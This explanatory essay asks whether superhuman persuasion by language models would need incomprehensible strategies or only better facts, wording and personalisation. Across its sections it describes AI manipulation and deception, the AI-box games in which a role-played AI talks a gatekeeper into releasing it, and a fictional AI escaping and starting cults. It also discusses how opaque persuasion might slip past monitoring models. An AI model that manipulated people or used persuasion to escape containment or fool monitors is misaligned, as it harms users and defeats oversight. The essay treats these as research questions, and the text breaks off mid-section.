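# Whether superhuman persuasion by language models would need incomprehensible strategies or only better wording, information and personalisation

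## What counts as superhuman persuasion, and what would make a strategy incomprehensible

Superhuman persuasion is the ability to change what people believe or do better than human persuaders can. Interest in it has grown with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can argue for almost any position on request. Writers on AI risk disagree about how a model far better than humans at persuasion would persuade people. Some expect it to use strategies that people could not recognise or understand. Others think ordinary improvements would be enough: more and better-chosen facts, better wording, knowledge of the listener and influence too subtle to notice. A third group doubts that persuasion can go much beyond what the best humans achieve.

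The three camps often use the same words for different things, so the words come first.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) defines influence broadly, as any change that someone brings about in another's beliefs or behaviour, and persuasion more narrowly, as influence that works on a person's judgement in a way the person could in principle resist. This definition of persuasion excludes force. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes coercion as narrowing someone's options until only one rational choice remains. A gunman who does this changes the victim's situation without needing to change the victim's mind. The distinction matters because in online arguments about "superpersuasion", one person is sometimes counting blackmail, bribery and drugs while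 the other means only talking.

Persuasion can also be divided by method into rational persuasion, which openly offers reasons and evidence that the listener can inspect, and manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how a person decides. Deception is manipulation that works through false beliefs. In an example from Susser and colleagues, someone who wants a partner to clean the house falsely announces a visit from a mother, and the partner makes a sensible decision based on a false premise. Jones and Bergen do not require an intention to deceive, because philosophers dispute whether a language model can have intentions or beliefs. Their definition therefore includes a model that misleads its reader by accidentally inventing a statistic. They reserve the term "strategic deception" for a system that can produce the truth but produces falsehoods when its instructions or rewards favour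 them.

The line between rational persuasion and manipulation is blurry, as Jones and Bergen admit. An advocate may offer ten true facts and leave out an eleventh that would weaken the case. The listener can check each fact but not how the advocate chose them. Philosophers also dispute whether manipulation has to be covert. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that a guilt trip can be manipulative even when the target sees exactly what is going on, and proposes that manipulation is marked by carelessness rather than concealment. Susser and colleagues would treat the open guilt trip as an attempt at hidden influence that failed to stay hidden. Jones and Bergen define manipulation as covert, so under their definition an open guilt trip is persuasion but not manipulation.

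### How researchers measure an effect

Researchers usually measure persuasion by asking people how much they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation. They randomly assign some people to a neutral conversation for comparison.

Here is an invented example. A thousand people begin with an average agreement of 50 with the statement that the voting age should be 16. Half of them chat with a computer about gardening and end at 51. The other half talk to a persuader and end at 60. The persuaded group moved ten points, but one of those points would probably have come anyway, perhaps just from answering the same question twice. The persuasive effect is what remains:

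(60 − 50) − (51 − 50) = 9 percentage points.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared the two groups' average opinions afterwards. In the example, that is 60 − 51, which gives the same nine points because both groups started with the same average. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) averaged three ratings per person, used a chat on a non-political subject as the neutral condition, and adjusted statistically for each person's starting opinion and the issue discussed.

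Nine points is an average. Every listener might move nine points, or one in ten might move ninety while the rest stay put. The second case should worry people more if the one in ten guards something important. The figure also doesn't mean that nine per cent of people changed sides, since someone who goes from 20 to 29 still disagrees. The possible change depends on where people start, and someone already at 95 can rise only five points. It is also easy to report agreement on a scale, and attitudes and actions do not always change together, so for one of their studies the 2026 team instead measured the share of a £1 bonus that people gave to charity after the conversation.

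### Better than which humans

"Superhuman" needs a comparison group, and researchers choose very different ones. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes a scheme by Morris and colleagues that grades a system by the share of people it outperforms on a task: more than half for "competent", more than 90 per cent for "expert", more than 99 per cent for "virtuoso", and everyone for "superhuman". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a stricter standard for superintelligence, which must outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. For persuasion, that would mean outdoing a whole campaign organisation, including its pollsters and speechwriters, not just its best speaker.

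OpenAI has used two very different thresholds for superhuman persuasion. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a plan for tracking catastrophic risks, had four levels of persuasive ability, ranging from the effect of a low-quality article, through typical human writing or a conversation with a typical person, to a "country-wide change agent". It used the word "superhuman" only for the top level, which required content strong enough to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), the safety report for one of its models, defined "clear superhuman performance" as anything above the 95th percentile of humans, using replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Raters scored how persuasive model replies and persuasive human replies seemed on a scale of 1 to 5, and the "percentile" was the chance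 that a random model reply scored above a random human one. A reply could score highly without changing anyone's opinion.

A model could easily meet the later threshold and still be unable to persuade anyone to hand over their savings. Neither threshold is current policy, since OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the framework and left it to usage rules and investigations of misuse.

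The word is still used loosely. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter on AI research, used the heading "Superpersuasion" for the finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that models now beat human experts in text conversation. The experts were elite competitive debaters and professional fundraisers, and the comparison also included the winners of an online persuasion tournament. This is strong competition, but it included no group of politicians, negotiators or experienced salespeople, and every persuader was a stranger to the listener. The finding therefore supports "better than these experts, in text, with strangers", which is a much weaker claim than "better than anyone in history". The historical comparison may be impossible to measure, because nobody ran a randomised trial on prophets or demagogues, and nobody knows how much of their success came from talk and how much from an audience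 that was waiting for them.

Persuasion can also be measured by total influence, added up over everyone a persuader reaches. A canvasser who moves each listener by nine points and speaks to twenty people a day produces 180 points of movement a day. A model that moves each listener by only three points but speaks to a million people produces three million. The model is superhuman in total influence, although it is the weaker persuader in any single conversation. OpenAI based its 2023 levels on this reasoning, because a model can produce persuasive content up to its own level of skill at almost no cost, so that even typical human ability would resemble "hiring a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce". Total influence can matter in an election, but it helps little when one particular person has to be persuaded, such as a guard who controls a door.

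### Four meanings of "incomprehensible"

The word "incomprehensible" causes more trouble than "superhuman", because at least four different things go under it.

"Incomprehensible" can mean that nobody would predict that the message works. The standard illustration comes from *Strong uncontainability*, an article on the theory of advanced AI. Someone from the tenth century who was asked how people of the twentieth might cool a house might suggest diverting a stream through the living room. Even with the exact blueprint of an air conditioner, they would not expect it to cool anything, because they do not know how pressure relates to temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor. The article calls an agent strongly uncontainable if it has strategies like that, which an observer who hears the whole plan would not expect to succeed without learning further facts. An example in persuasion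 would be a conversation in which the persuader asks about the listener's breakfast, mentions a childhood street and tells a dull story about a bus, after which the listener switches parties. Experienced campaigners who read the transcript beforehand would have predicted that it would fail.

This is a stronger condition than surprise. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, from an online reference work on AI alignment, distinguishes it from the unpredictability of a better player. Nobody weaker than the chess computer Deep Blue could say where it would move next, since anyone who could would play as well as Deep Blue. But the spectators knew the rules and could recognise checkmate. Similarly, a good barrister's next question may be impossible to guess but easy to appreciate once asked. An unforeseeable strategy can also be easy to read. The bus story is in plain English, but a reader would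 see no reason to think it would work.

A strategy could also be incomprehensible in the sense that nobody can explain its success afterwards. The tenth-century observer's machine is not incomprehensible in this sense, because the observer could study physics and come to understand it. *Strong uncontainability* ends by asking whether a superintelligence would have powers that it could not explain to people even after they had seen them at work, as with a chimpanzee that encounters an air conditioner. In a weaker and more familiar version, an advertiser tries two hundred headlines, one wins by a wide margin, and no one in the office knows why, though very likely someone could find out. The alarming arguments need something closer to a limit of the human mind than to a lack of research.

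Often, though, people who call an influence incomprehensible mean only that its target does not notice it. Susser and colleagues define covert influence as influence that people are not conscious of and could not easily become conscious of if they tried to work out what was affecting their decision. One of their examples is a cafeteria that puts the healthy food at eye level. The manager knows why diners take more salad, even though the diners don't. An outsider can detect this kind of influence by reading the records.

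Finally, the message may be easy to understand even though nobody could follow the search that found it. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, formalises this idea by asking whether a persuader can select, from a set of true facts, a subset R that raises the listener's belief in a claim E to a chosen threshold p, so that P(E | R) ≥ p.

A persuader can shift a listener's belief by choosing which facts to mention. Suppose a listener thinks four explanations of a fire are equally likely, two involving arson and two involving an accident. One fact rules out one of the accidents, which raises the listener's belief in arson from 1/2 to 2/3. Another fact rules out one of the arson explanations, so anyone who hears both facts is back at 1/2. A persuader who wants a verdict of arson will mention only the first fact. The choice is obvious with two facts because there are only four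 possible selections, but forty facts allow about a trillion, and each fact can change how the others affect the listener's belief. Finding a good selection may then take an enormous search, even though checking any one selection takes only quick arithmetic.

Wojtowicz offered a proof that the problem is hard in this technical sense, but Grastien (2025), in *Complexity Results of Persuasion*, found a mistake in it. The proof relied on the special case in which the listener must become completely certain. That case is easy because true facts can only rule possibilities out, so the persuader can reveal everything and see whether any unwelcome possibility survives. Grastien then gave a new proof that the general problem, where the threshold can fall short of certainty, is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in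 every case.

The theorem is about worst cases and applies to machines as much as to people. It also assumes a listener who takes the facts at face value and never wonders what the speaker left out. Still, a model that knows more and searches longer could plausibly find selections of facts that no human advocate would, and a reader could see at once why they convince.

Only the first two meanings describe an opaque strategy, meaning one that people could not recognise as effective beforehand or could not explain even afterwards. Unnoticed influence and plain messages found through vast searches are ordinary gains, because somebody who looks at them can understand them. Much of the disagreement comes from switching between these meanings. Suppose a shopping chatbot steers its customers by the order in which it lists products. One writer presents this as a foretaste of persuasion beyond human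 understanding, and another replies that psychologists have known about order effects for decades. The two writers are not contradicting each other, because the first is describing influence that the customers did not notice and the second is saying that psychologists can explain it.

### A ladder of levels

An informal ladder from online debate about "superpersuasion" helps show how far each camp thinks persuasion can go. It has five levels, and the fourth has two versions. The placements in the right-hand column are rough because people within each camp differ.

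| Level | What the persuader can do | Who stops about here |
|---|---|---|
| Subhuman | Convince people of some things, but less well than a friend or a reasonably good salesperson | Almost nobody |
| Ordinary human | Do as well as a friend who badly wants something, or the best seller at the local car dealership | The firmest sceptics |
| Charismatic leader | Match the most persuasive people in history, and win a listener's life for a new cause | Most of those who expect a low ceiling |
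| Hypnotic, through numbers and fit | Do the same to very many people at once, with a separate approach to each and one goal for all | Those who expect ordinary gains to be enough |
| Hypnotic, through strange means | Get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means that seem incomprehensible | Many of those who expect opaque strategies |
| Arbitrary control | Produce any action the body is capable of, with nothing but words or sounds | The most extreme version of that view |

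The dispute about means is sharpest at the hypnotic level, which has two versions. Both go well beyond what the most persuasive humans achieve, but only one uses strategies that people could understand.

How persuasive a strategy is and how hard it is to understand are separate questions, but the ladder combines them near the top. An opaque strategy might add only one point on the agreement scale, which would be scientifically interesting but not very dangerous, while a persuader whose methods are perfectly intelligible might win over half a country. Results on the agreement scale are also hard to place on the ladder. Moving a stranger nine points on the voting age in a quarter of an hour may be more than the best car dealer could manage, but it is a different kind of achievement from getting that stranger to give up a job and a family for a cause.

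## The case that the strongest persuasion would use routes people do not understand

People who expect opaque strategies usually reason from a general claim about intelligence. They argue that an agent that knows much more than its observers will often find its best plans in areas the observers do not understand. They expect this to hold for persuasion as well as engineering, since people understand the human mind far less well than they understand machines such as refrigerators.

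### From air conditioners to minds

A tenth-century observer who rejects the blueprint of an air conditioner makes a reasonable judgement that is wrong only because they lack some facts about physics. Strong uncontainability means that an agent has at least one good plan that the observer thinks is unlikely to work, but would think likely to work if they knew the missing facts. An agent can have this advantage over an observer in one domain and lack it in another. Nobody has it at noughts and crosses, where any competent player can force a draw. People in the twentieth century had it over people in the tenth at cooling houses, and arguably at most practical problems on which they were willing to spend a lot of money.

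A model that argues in ways people cannot follow may just be arguing badly. Arbital points out that a program less competent than a human can still be unpredictable if it searches among options that people find hard to handle. It suggests that most anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour fit this description.

The step to persuasion depends on a claim about human psychology. The mind is very complicated, many of its workings are unknown, and the weaknesses found so far were often surprising, so those still to be found probably will be too. In the 1970s, for instance, psychologists showed that the number on a spun wheel could pull people's guesses about an unrelated quantity towards it. But this example also weakens the argument, because anyone can now understand the effect from a one-sentence description, however surprising it was at first. The experiment also tested guesses about things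 people hardly know, so it doesn't show that a similar effect could change their loyalties.

*We are already in a persuasion-transformed world and must take precautions*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, suggests why orators, priests and salespeople could have missed powerful ways to influence the human mind despite thousands of years of trying. It compares the mind's undiscovered weaknesses to "zero days", the security term for software flaws that attackers can use because no defender knows about them yet. Any mind that evolved naturally would have them, the post argues, because evolution produces a patchwork that then has to operate outside the environment that shaped it. But a civilisation would barely begin to find them until it recorded the behaviour of thousands or millions of people for several hours a day and searched the records for correlations. On this account, the orators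 lacked the data that social media companies now have. The explanation is plausible, but correlations in such data are most likely to reveal what keeps people scrolling, which would not necessarily change their minds.

Proponents also argue from history. People of the tenth century could not have contained people of the twentieth, although both had the same kind of brain. Earlier generations that trusted their understanding of nature turned out to be missing large parts of it, so the present generation probably still has important things to learn.

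This induction is stronger for physics than for persuasion. Engineers today are far better at cooling houses than anyone was in the tenth century, but speechwriters still learn from Aristotle and Cicero, and a tenth-century bishop would recognise much of what a campaign consultant does. A defender of the view can reply that psychology has not yet had its equivalent of modern physics, just as alchemists achieved little for centuries before chemistry had a proper theory. That may be right, but we cannot tell from the historical record whether persuasion is a science that has yet to develop or a craft already near its limit.

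The people who developed the idea of strong uncontainability also gave reasons to doubt it. Some domains are understood well enough to rule out certain outcomes. Chemists have measured the rules of chemistry precisely and know how they arise from the behaviour of molecules, so they can be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. This argument hardly applies to human minds at present, because psychology has no comparably precise theory that could be used to work out what words cannot do.

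The Fermi paradox also gives weak evidence against faster-than-light travel, but it doesn't help settle whether far stronger persuasion is possible. The paradox is that the universe looks empty although other civilisations have had plenty of time to spread through it, and faster-than-light travel would make that emptiness even harder to explain. The same reasoning does not apply to persuasion, because we could not tell through a telescope whether a species had learned to persuade its members of anything.

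The objections therefore limit what a superintelligence could do with matter much more than what it could do with people. So the same writers ask whether an AI could be made safe by cutting it off from people, so that it cannot draw on the richness of human psychology. They leave open whether the highest reasonable confidence in such containment would be nearer 20 or 80 per cent, even for an AI with no rich output channel.

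### Unexpected moves in games

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators at first suspected was a mistake. It was the 37th move of the second game, which AlphaGo went on to win. Professionals had centuries of recorded games to study, but their training had not led them to expect that move. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games and partly by playing against itself.

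Self-play of this kind relies on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Researchers have used it to train systems that do backflips, fly helicopters and play Go better than the researchers can themselves. Jones and Bergen suggest that rewarding a model for persuading readers could similarly produce arguments that work in ways "unfathomable to human operators". The model would find weaknesses in epistemic vigilance, the habits that protect people from believing whatever they hear.

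Move 37 was unexpected, but professionals could follow the rest of the game and see what the stone was doing there. In that respect, it was more like a barrister's brilliant question than the dull story about a bus that makes a listener switch parties. The game analogy therefore supports the claim that a trained system can find strong options that experts would overlook, but gives much less support to the claim that the experts would still be baffled afterwards.

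Go also suits this kind of training unusually well. The rules determine exactly who won, and a computer can play itself millions of times. By contrast, a conversation with a human listener takes minutes rather than a fraction of a second and usually costs money. The listener may also misreport an opinion, and cannot forget the conversation to hear another version of it.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that opinions after a conversation vary between people with a standard deviation of 25 points on the 0 to 100 scale. A researcher compares two strategies and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d points between them, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The number of listeners needed for each strategy is about

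n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / d² = 9,800 / d².

A difference of one point takes about 9,800 listeners per strategy. A difference of thirty points takes eleven.

So noisy feedback would hide a weak opaque strategy but not a very strong one, which would stand out after a couple of dozen conversations if a model ever tried it. Getting the model to try it is the hard part, because reinforcement learning mostly proceeds in small steps, by rewarding whatever already works slightly better than the alternatives. If the questions about breakfast, the childhood street and the bus story changed a listener's vote only in exactly that combination, a conversation with two of the three would earn no more reward than small talk, and training would not push the model towards adding the third. Strange strategies are much easier to find if weaker versions also work a little.

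Jones and Bergen list cheaper and faster sources of feedback, including clicks, users' sentiment, agreement in conversation and practice against other language models. One of the studies they review found that models' judgements of persuasiveness matched people's fairly well. A simulated listener could therefore help a model improve at familiar kinds of argument. It would help much less with opaque ones, because a model that learned about persuasion from human writing would probably rate the bus story as low as a human expert would. A trick that works on the simulated listener may also exploit a flaw that only the simulation has. The analogy with Go is therefore strongest for a company that could reward its model directly for what very large numbers of real users later did.

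### The AI-box experiments

The best-known evidence for this view is a role-playing game first played in 2002 by Eliezer Yudkowsky. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Some people had proposed keeping an advanced AI in sealed hardware, with only a text channel to its programmers. They could not imagine anything it might say that would make them let it out, so Yudkowsky offered to play the AI and try to persuade them.

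The other player is the gatekeeper, who alone decides whether to release the AI. The two talk in a private text chat for at least two hours. The gatekeeper must keep talking but can resist in any way, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character. The AI player can lie and can promise anything within the story, but cannot offer real money or make real threats. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can announce one, which is then genuine within the game. A release counts only if the gatekeeper grants it knowingly and voluntarily. Afterwards the players reveal only the outcome, unless both agree to say more.

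Yudkowsky wrote most of these rules after the first two games, for which the players had agreed only on secrecy and the minimum length. Nathan Russell let the AI out in March 2002 and David McFadzean did the same in July, although Yudkowsky would have paid them $10 and $20 respectively if they had kept it in. People later offered stakes in the thousands of dollars. Yudkowsky played three more games, won the first, lost the other two and stopped.

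Other people's results are also mixed. Tuxedage's 2013 LessWrong post, *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reports one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI, though Tuxedage wondered whether the latter was luck. The post describes AI victories as the exception. *AI Box Experiment Update #3* then reports two further games, both of which Tuxedage lost as the AI. One lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words, and Tuxedage would have received $750 for winning it. More recently, *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a gatekeeper's defeat, and *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection* describes a successful defence. Nobody has a complete list of games, so there is no meaningful success rate.

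Some people in the games had assumed that no argument could move them because they could not imagine one, and they were wrong. That inference is therefore unreliable, which gives some support to the case for opaque strategies, because that case depends on routes that nobody can picture in advance.

But a person thought of and typed everything the AI said, so the games show at most that human-level talk can sometimes get people to do what they had resolved not to do. It is reasonable to expect a superintelligence to do better than Yudkowsky, but it might do so through ordinary gains, using the same kind of talk while being quicker, more patient and better informed.

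The transcripts might show what sort of persuasion worked, but the players have not published them. Yudkowsky justifies this in his rules by saying that people who read how a gatekeeper lost would tell themselves it would not have worked on them. This worry about hindsight is fair, but secrecy also prevents the most relevant test, which would be to show experienced persuaders a transcript without its ending and ask them to predict the outcome. Outsiders also cannot rule out that a gatekeeper took a bribe, or lost on purpose to make people take AI more seriously. Yudkowsky's two defeats with large sums at stake are evidence against habitual collusion, since a player who could arrange wins would hardly have arranged to lose those games. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". One reader, Hal Finney, proposed interviewing the gatekeeper publicly before each game, so that outsiders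 could see how firm the refusal was at the start.

A real gatekeeper would have far more to lose than $10 or $20, which could make them harder to persuade. But a real AI might have months instead of two hours, and it might not need the gatekeeper's permission if it could find a technical way out.

The effect on the gatekeepers did not always last. When other forum members asked the person who had released Tuxedage's AI whether the decision still seemed right, the gatekeeper thought about it and said no. One of Yudkowsky's gatekeepers still supported confining AI systems after releasing one in the game. This would help little in a real case, where a single release could be irreversible, but it suggests that the games produced a decision under pressure more than a lasting change of belief.

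### Persuasion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that an AI much smarter than people, built with anything like current methods, would kill everyone. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they write that a sufficiently smart AI "likely could" manipulate even the most paranoid gatekeeper. They add that people often mistake this for their main argument.

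Their main argument is that an AI that cannot affect the world is safe but useless, and any channel that makes it useful can also do harm. Suppose the AI can talk only to one person, Alice, and its makers hope she will use its help to build technology that no human could have designed. Alice will have to carry out many steps she does not fully understand, so the AI can act in the world through her.

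Alice does not need to hear anything like the bus story. She follows the AI's instructions because it is supposed to know more than she does, and such deference is one of the most familiar forms of influence. The argument has the same structure as the air conditioner example, in that Alice cannot understand the machine she is building, but the persuasion is ordinary.

According to a footnote on the same page, which retells one of the box games, there was "no clever trick to it" and Yudkowsky "just did it the hard way". In this version the gatekeeper risked $20 and Yudkowsky nothing, whereas in the 2002 account Yudkowsky would have paid, so even the stakes are uncertain. But if the footnote is right about the method, the most famous successes in this debate did not depend on an opaque strategy.

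The book's closest examples of strange routes into the mind are optical illusions. According to *A New Way to Discover Optical Illusions*, another page of the supplement, research on vision has led to illusions that people could not have produced fifty years ago except by an unlikely accident. Researchers worked out the "curvature blindness" illusion from first principles in about 2017. In 2022 Bruno Laeng and colleagues published a picture of an expanding black hole that makes viewers' pupils widen more than a merely darker target does, as if the viewers were about to enter a dark space. A model of colour vision predicted colour sensations that no physical object could produce, and people can have them under the right conditions.

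These examples support an important part of the view. The brain responds to some inputs in ways that hardly anyone would guess, and researchers can use a theory of how it works to find them. Understanding an illusion also does not always stop a viewer from seeing it. But all the examples are visual. They change what people see or how their pupils react, not what they decide, and the researchers who designed them can explain them. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) reports in *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* that images altered to mislead vision programs also affect people, and fears that AI will make targeted manipulation possible. That finding is also about images, and does not show that arguments can affect people in the same way.

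The story at the centre of the book uses rather old-fashioned persuasion that a con artist would understand. The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* summarises how a fictional AI called Sable escapes, starts cults whose members happily serve it, funds organised crime and gets money from someone it has manipulated with gambling wins. The stranger parts of the story come later and involve tiny machines as strong as diamonds. When the authors predict that people will face something they "didn't even think was possible", they are talking about technology. The supplement to the book's sixth chapter, which includes the pages on boxing and on illusions, covers nine topics, none of which is persuasion as such.

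Reviewers have treated the claim about unknown strategies as one about power in general. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reports the book's claim that a superintelligence could find strategies no human can currently anticipate, and replies that intelligence is not the same as power. Kraus argues that better security at AI companies and laboratories would be a real obstacle, as would cheap language models that check everything the superintelligence writes for signs of malice. An opaque persuasive strategy would be a problem for these monitors, because a model trained on human judgements may not flag text that looks harmless to people, such as a dull story about a bus.

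Mowshowitz (2025), in *Book Review*, largely agrees with the book and compares the situation to chess, where a player can be sure of losing to a stronger opponent without knowing which moves will beat them. Mowshowitz adds that in the real world the loser probably would not know the reason even afterwards, but also argues that the superintelligence would still win if every unknown technique were ruled out. If so, the book's conclusion does not depend on persuasion that people do not understand.

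### What would have to be true

The view is right only if the human mind has routes to belief or action that people would not recognise even when reading the transcript. The illusions make this more believable, but they concern perception rather than belief or action.

Words must also be able to reach these routes. The illusions page describes experiments in which a picture becomes almost invisible if it flashes at a low point in a rhythm of brain activity. A chatbot could make little use of such an effect because it does not control when its user reads a word. Speech gives a model control over timing and tone, but still only limited access to the brain. The box games show that text can overcome a firm refusal, though a human player found the methods that worked.

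Finally, a model must find these routes, either by trying things on people or by developing a theory of the mind that can predict what would work. AlphaGo's success supports the first method only for cases where feedback is plentiful and near misses earn some reward. People used the second method to invent the air conditioner and discover some of the illusions. It takes far fewer trials but requires a science of persuasion that nobody has yet.

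Each condition depends on the one before, so doubt about any of them lowers the chance that all three hold. If the first has a 60 per cent chance, and each of the others has a 60 per cent chance when the earlier ones hold, the chance of all three is about 22 per cent.

Even if there are routes to persuasion that people do not understand, they would have to work better than the familiar ones. A model trained to get results will settle on whatever earns the most reward. If good facts, patience and a close knowledge of the listener already persuade people, nothing in its training will push it towards strategies people do not understand.

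## The case that ordinary improvements, added together, are enough

People who think ordinary improvements are enough expect a language model to outdo human persuaders by using the same methods with more knowledge, more patience and far more time. A salesperson would recognise each of these methods, though their combined effect would be new.

### Standard tactics and scarce attention

The fullest early version of this view is *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), an essay by AI safety researcher Beth Barnes that draws heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman. Barnes guesses that persuading most people is largely a matter of "fairly standard tactics, rhetorical flourish, and faking appropriate group affiliation and empathy". Language models learn by imitating text, so they should pick up these techniques easily. Building a long, consistent argument might be harder for them, but persuaders seldom need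 one.

Barnes doubts that most existing persuasion works well. Political canvassing seems to have small effects, and only about 5 per cent of Americans changed which main party they leaned towards between 2011 and 2017. We might also expect people to have evolved some resistance, since ancestors who let untrusted strangers talk them into things would have suffered badly for it. But short messages from strangers may be a poor guide to what an AI could do. Friends and partners probably influence people much more, though this is hard to measure. No campaign can afford to have a sympathetic person spend every evening with each voter, but a company with a popular chatbot could provide something close to that. Its AI might therefore have a very large effect with only ordinary human skill.

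Barnes describes three systems precisely enough that somebody could test for them.

| System | What people do | What happens to about half of them | Barnes's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | Talk for as long as they like to a charismatic avatar, after a warning that it may lie and can fake videos | For the next few days they trust it above other sources, unless another system talks them out of it | 15% |
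| Companion | Interact freely with a persona tailored to them | After some months they have an emotional bond with it, and it affects their opinions as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | Interact freely with an assistant tailored to them | They expect it to be more reliable than their friends on questions they cannot check, let it filter their news and become locked in to the product | 30% |

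Each probability is the chance that the technology becomes possible at least a year before AI can plan over long periods, given about $100 million of work on top of general progress. Barnes thought such a gap plausible, though far from certain, because a persuasive conversation lasts only minutes or hours and so is much easier to train for than a plan that takes months. The essay calls the figures "very made-up numbers".

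None of the three systems needs an opaque strategy. The highly competent persuader only has to win enough trust that people come back before the effect wears off, so it doesn't need to convert anyone permanently. The assistant relies on ordinary deference. Its users see that it was right about things they can check, such as train times and recipes, so they also trust it on questions they can't check, such as whether a pension reform is fair.

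One reader replied that even these systems were too exotic. The reader imagined AI making censorship a hundred times cheaper by 2026 and doubling the effect of propaganda, without any charming avatars. Ideologies with these tools would then win followers from those without them. Checking this forecast would require a record of the cost of censorship and the effect of propaganda over the years, which the reader wished someone would keep.

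### How the forecast looks in late 2026

Barnes has proved right about skill. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models are now more persuasive than selected human experts in text conversations with strangers, and a companion or assistant would not need to be that good.

Some evidence also suggests that time matters, as Barnes supposed. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship advice with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some of the chatbots remembered earlier sessions or had a summary of the user's answers to a survey, while others knew nothing about the user. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on whether it knew anything about them. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports experiments in which people who had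 shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human for this in future, although they made that choice immediately after the conversation.

People can feel close to a chatbot without adopting its politics, and may trust an assistant without asking it about politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, shortly before the American midterm elections. About 5.75 per cent of US conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only about 0.01 per cent asked for a voting recommendation. Barnes's assistant could also influence people by choosing which news they see, which these figures don't measure.

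So the forecast was right about ability, but its claim about influence remains untested because none of these studies followed people for months to see whether an AI companion changed their opinions as a partner would.

### Many ordinary advantages in one persuader

Mowshowitz has listed the advantages a machine could combine. It could start by imitating the best human persuaders and improve from there. It could correctly read every signal the listener gives, draw on a huge store of knowledge, and search through possible conversations before choosing a reply. It would have unlimited time to think and would never make a stupid or emotional mistake.

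The search would work roughly as in chess. The model would consider several replies, simulate how the listener might answer each one, continue the imagined conversations for a few turns and pick the reply that most often led to a good outcome. With five candidate replies and four likely answers at each turn, looking three turns ahead means comparing (5 × 4)³ = 8,000 conversations. No human negotiator could do that during a pause, but anyone could read the most successful conversation and see why it might work. The weakness, as in training, is that the simulated listener may have flaws that real people lack.

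Some human persuaders have most of these advantages in part, but nobody has them all. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, written after work on a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, similarly argues that a superintelligence could at least combine different persuasive talents, such as Bill Clinton's charm, Otto von Bismarck's statecraft and Taylor Swift's hold on her fans. It asks readers who think they are immune to charm to think of their favourite writer instead.

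How much would this combination add? Imagine ten persuaders, each of whom can win over 10 per cent of listeners. If each succeeds with an independent tenth of the population, then a machine that could imitate all ten, and knew which to imitate for whom, would win over

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent.

If ten persuaders each win over the same gullible 10 per cent of people, a machine that combines their approaches will still win over only 10 per cent. The argument therefore depends on how much the persuaders' audiences overlap. Personal experience suggests that different people fall for different persuaders, but this falls far short of showing that the audiences are independent. The machine must also work out which approach suits which listener, and personalising messages has so far added little in the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

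Astral Codex Ten also offers a reason to expect room above the best humans. If nature limited runners to 15 miles an hour, many athletes would be bunched up at that speed. Instead, a few people such as Usain Bolt stand out at the far end of a bell curve, which suggests that the record depends on how many people there are to choose from. Clinton's charisma looks like the same sort of outlier, so it would be a strange coincidence if he were exactly at the limit. This is a fair argument against a ceiling at the human record, but it doesn't show how far above the record the ceiling is. Charisma also hasn't been measured the way running speed has, so we don't know that the best persuaders aren't bunched up. The essay weakly predicts only a few more steps along the line from a popular schoolfriend through a very good salesperson to Steve Jobs.

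### How small edges add up

A few more steps might be enough if the persuader gets many chances. Suppose it needs a series of yes-or-no decisions to go its way, and wins each with probability p. If the decisions are independent, the chance of winning at least k out of n is

P(at least k) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i decisions from n.

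| Goal | With a 50% chance each time | With a 60% chance each time |
|---|---|---|
| Win at least 6 of 10 | 38% | 63% |
| Win at least 51 of 100 | 46% | 97% |
| Win all 10 of 10 | 0.1% | 0.6% |

A persuader with a 60 per cent chance of winning each decision will often fail in a single conversation, but it is nearly certain to win a majority of a hundred decisions. It wins 60 on average, and luck typically shifts that total by only about five in either direction, so it rarely wins fewer than 51. A persuader with a 51 per cent chance is about as certain to win a majority over roughly 9,000 decisions.

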